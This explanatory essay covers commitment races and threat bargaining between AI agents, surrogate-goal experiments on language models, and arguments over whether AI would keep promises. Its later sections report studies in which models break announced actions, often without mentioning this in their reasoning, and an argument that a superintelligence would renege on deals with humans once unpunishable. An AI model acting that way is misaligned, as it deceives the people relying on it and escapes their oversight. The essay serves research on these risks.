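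Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and each can commit, before hearing from the other, to accept no less than $70. If only one commits, it gets $70 and the other settles for $30. If neither commits, they split the money evenly. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Committing is better if the other agent commits less than 40% of the time. If both commit exactly 40% of the time, neither can gain by changing. They then fight in 16% of cases and get $42 each on average, compared with $50 if neither could commit.

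Agents can make incompatible commitments without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by slightly different standards of fairness. Suppose they are dividing $100, and one gains from every dollar while the other has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands total $117 and can't both be met. Both are then like the obstinate bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model, except that neither is pretending. Unlike two angry people, who might calm down and compromise, they remain bound by their commitments.

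Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this problem, because the race rewards committing before they have thought it through. They may be much less wise when they commit than when they meet. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for AIs, because people can't make lifelong commitments at will and an AI might do so by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and nobody has observed such a race between real AI systems.

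DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026, gives a more detailed account. Two agents first choose the programs that will bargain for them. Before settling on a program, an agent can commit to part of one, such as never accepting less than half. It can also keep thinking, or open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Once each agent knows which program the other has chosen, the programs exchange demands. If the demands are incompatible, each agent does what its program prescribes for that case, which may be to walk away or fight.

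Closing a channel is a defence against bullying, because an agent gains nothing by committing to a high demand if the other agent can't find out about it. But if both close their channels, they may commit to incompatible demands without knowing it. In the $100 example, each agent chose without knowing what the other had committed to.

A conditional program could avoid this conflict by demanding $67 but accepting a compromise if the other side's demand is incompatible and its program contains the same clause. DiGiovanni lists conditional renegotiation among the commitment abilities that the AIs themselves might develop. The model doesn't assume that agents will find such solutions or correctly predict each other's commitments, so the 16% above could be too low or too high. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that only two agents interact at a time, so it leaves out reputation.

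### Threats against something worthless

Another approach accepts that some threats will fail and tries to make the failures harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and an AI agent makes Bob's decisions. It works in four steps:

1. Alice could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves.
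2. Bob makes his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. This is a surrogate goal, and it has to be something that does Bob no harm.
3. Alice learns of this and threatens to burn $100 instead. The threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work.
4. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

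Suppose Bob would lose 4 by leaving the market and 10 if Alice ran the advertisements, and his agent gives in to 70% of threats. His expected loss is 5.8 with ordinary threats and 2.8 with the surrogate goal, and Alice is no worse off. If the agent gave in to only 50% of surrogate threats, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. If it treats both kinds of threat the same, she has no reason to prefer either, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertisements.

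Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

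The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another split the task into three steps, each with its own prompt. The model first decided whether it faced a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding real one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. A variant trained the model to do the rewriting. The last method trained GPT-3.5 on suitable responses to both kinds of threat.

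The researchers compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to real ones. They also tested whether the surrogate goal affected the model's behaviour in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% |
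| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Training on responses | Best | About 9% |

The figure for the simple prompt applies when the model reasoned before answering. The figure exceeded 10% when the model answered without reasoning first. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has smaller side effects, but with this method GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

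The models also had trouble with threats in general. In early tests, some never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake very salty bread, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is easy to exploit, whether or not it has a surrogate goal.

These experiments included no threatener, so they don't show whether one would switch to the harmless threat. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burned money, which again raises the problem of verification. If she doubts it, she will threaten advertisements as before. The experiments also let the target only give in or refuse. A real target could take countermeasures, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a surrogate threat would be.

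### Would an AI keep its word?

Promises between an AI and a person raise a different difficulty, because the person can't read the AI's mind. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if people let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for the promise of a good future, the AI wouldn't keep that promise.

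Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a reputation for honesty brings benefits only in the distant future, and that evolution had trouble producing people who keep their word exactly when it will benefit them. It was easier for evolution to produce people with a general distaste for cheating, so people sometimes keep promises that gain them nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is very unlikely to give an AI the same distaste. Without it, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its word, and it would have none once nobody could punish it.

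They also argue that an AI that could bind itself wouldn't solve the problem, because people couldn't tell it from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. They compare trusting such an AI to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and a salesman's assurances don't help if dishonest salesmen give the same ones. Two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other, as the proof-based programs do, and so keep their deals with each other while breaking their deals with people.

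The argument about honour is the weakest part when applied to language models, because they can pick up the human shortcut from text written by people who already have it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but they expect the trait to fail in a superintelligence, which they would regard as a different individual from the AI that made the promise. Experiments on current models can't settle whether the trait would fail in a superintelligence.

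Experiments on how well current models keep their word have had mixed results. Claude 4.6 cooperated with every generous partner in the last round of de Melo and colleagues' game, when it could have gained by defecting. But *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning the change in their reasoning. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make the promises they broke, and some of the departures harmed nobody.

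In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had privately planned to break. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a model's honesty in one setting is weak evidence of its honesty in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, which produced unequal payoffs from the first round.

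*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines cases where an agent promises something its set-up doesn't let it do. For example, an agent without lasting memory might promise to remember a request next week, but neither honour nor guilt would help it keep that promise.

Reputation can replace honour as a reason to keep promises while there are more deals to come. *CoopEval* (2026) includes reputation among the mechanisms that can sustain cooperation between language-model agents, along with repeated play, contracts and mediators that announce their plans in advance. But an AI that intends to break its word when the stakes are highest has good reason to keep it until then. The deal Yudkowsky and Soares describe is like the last round of a repeated game, where reputation stops working. Their objection is much weaker for an AI agent that buys supplies, because its owner and its suppliers can still refuse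 to deal with it again.
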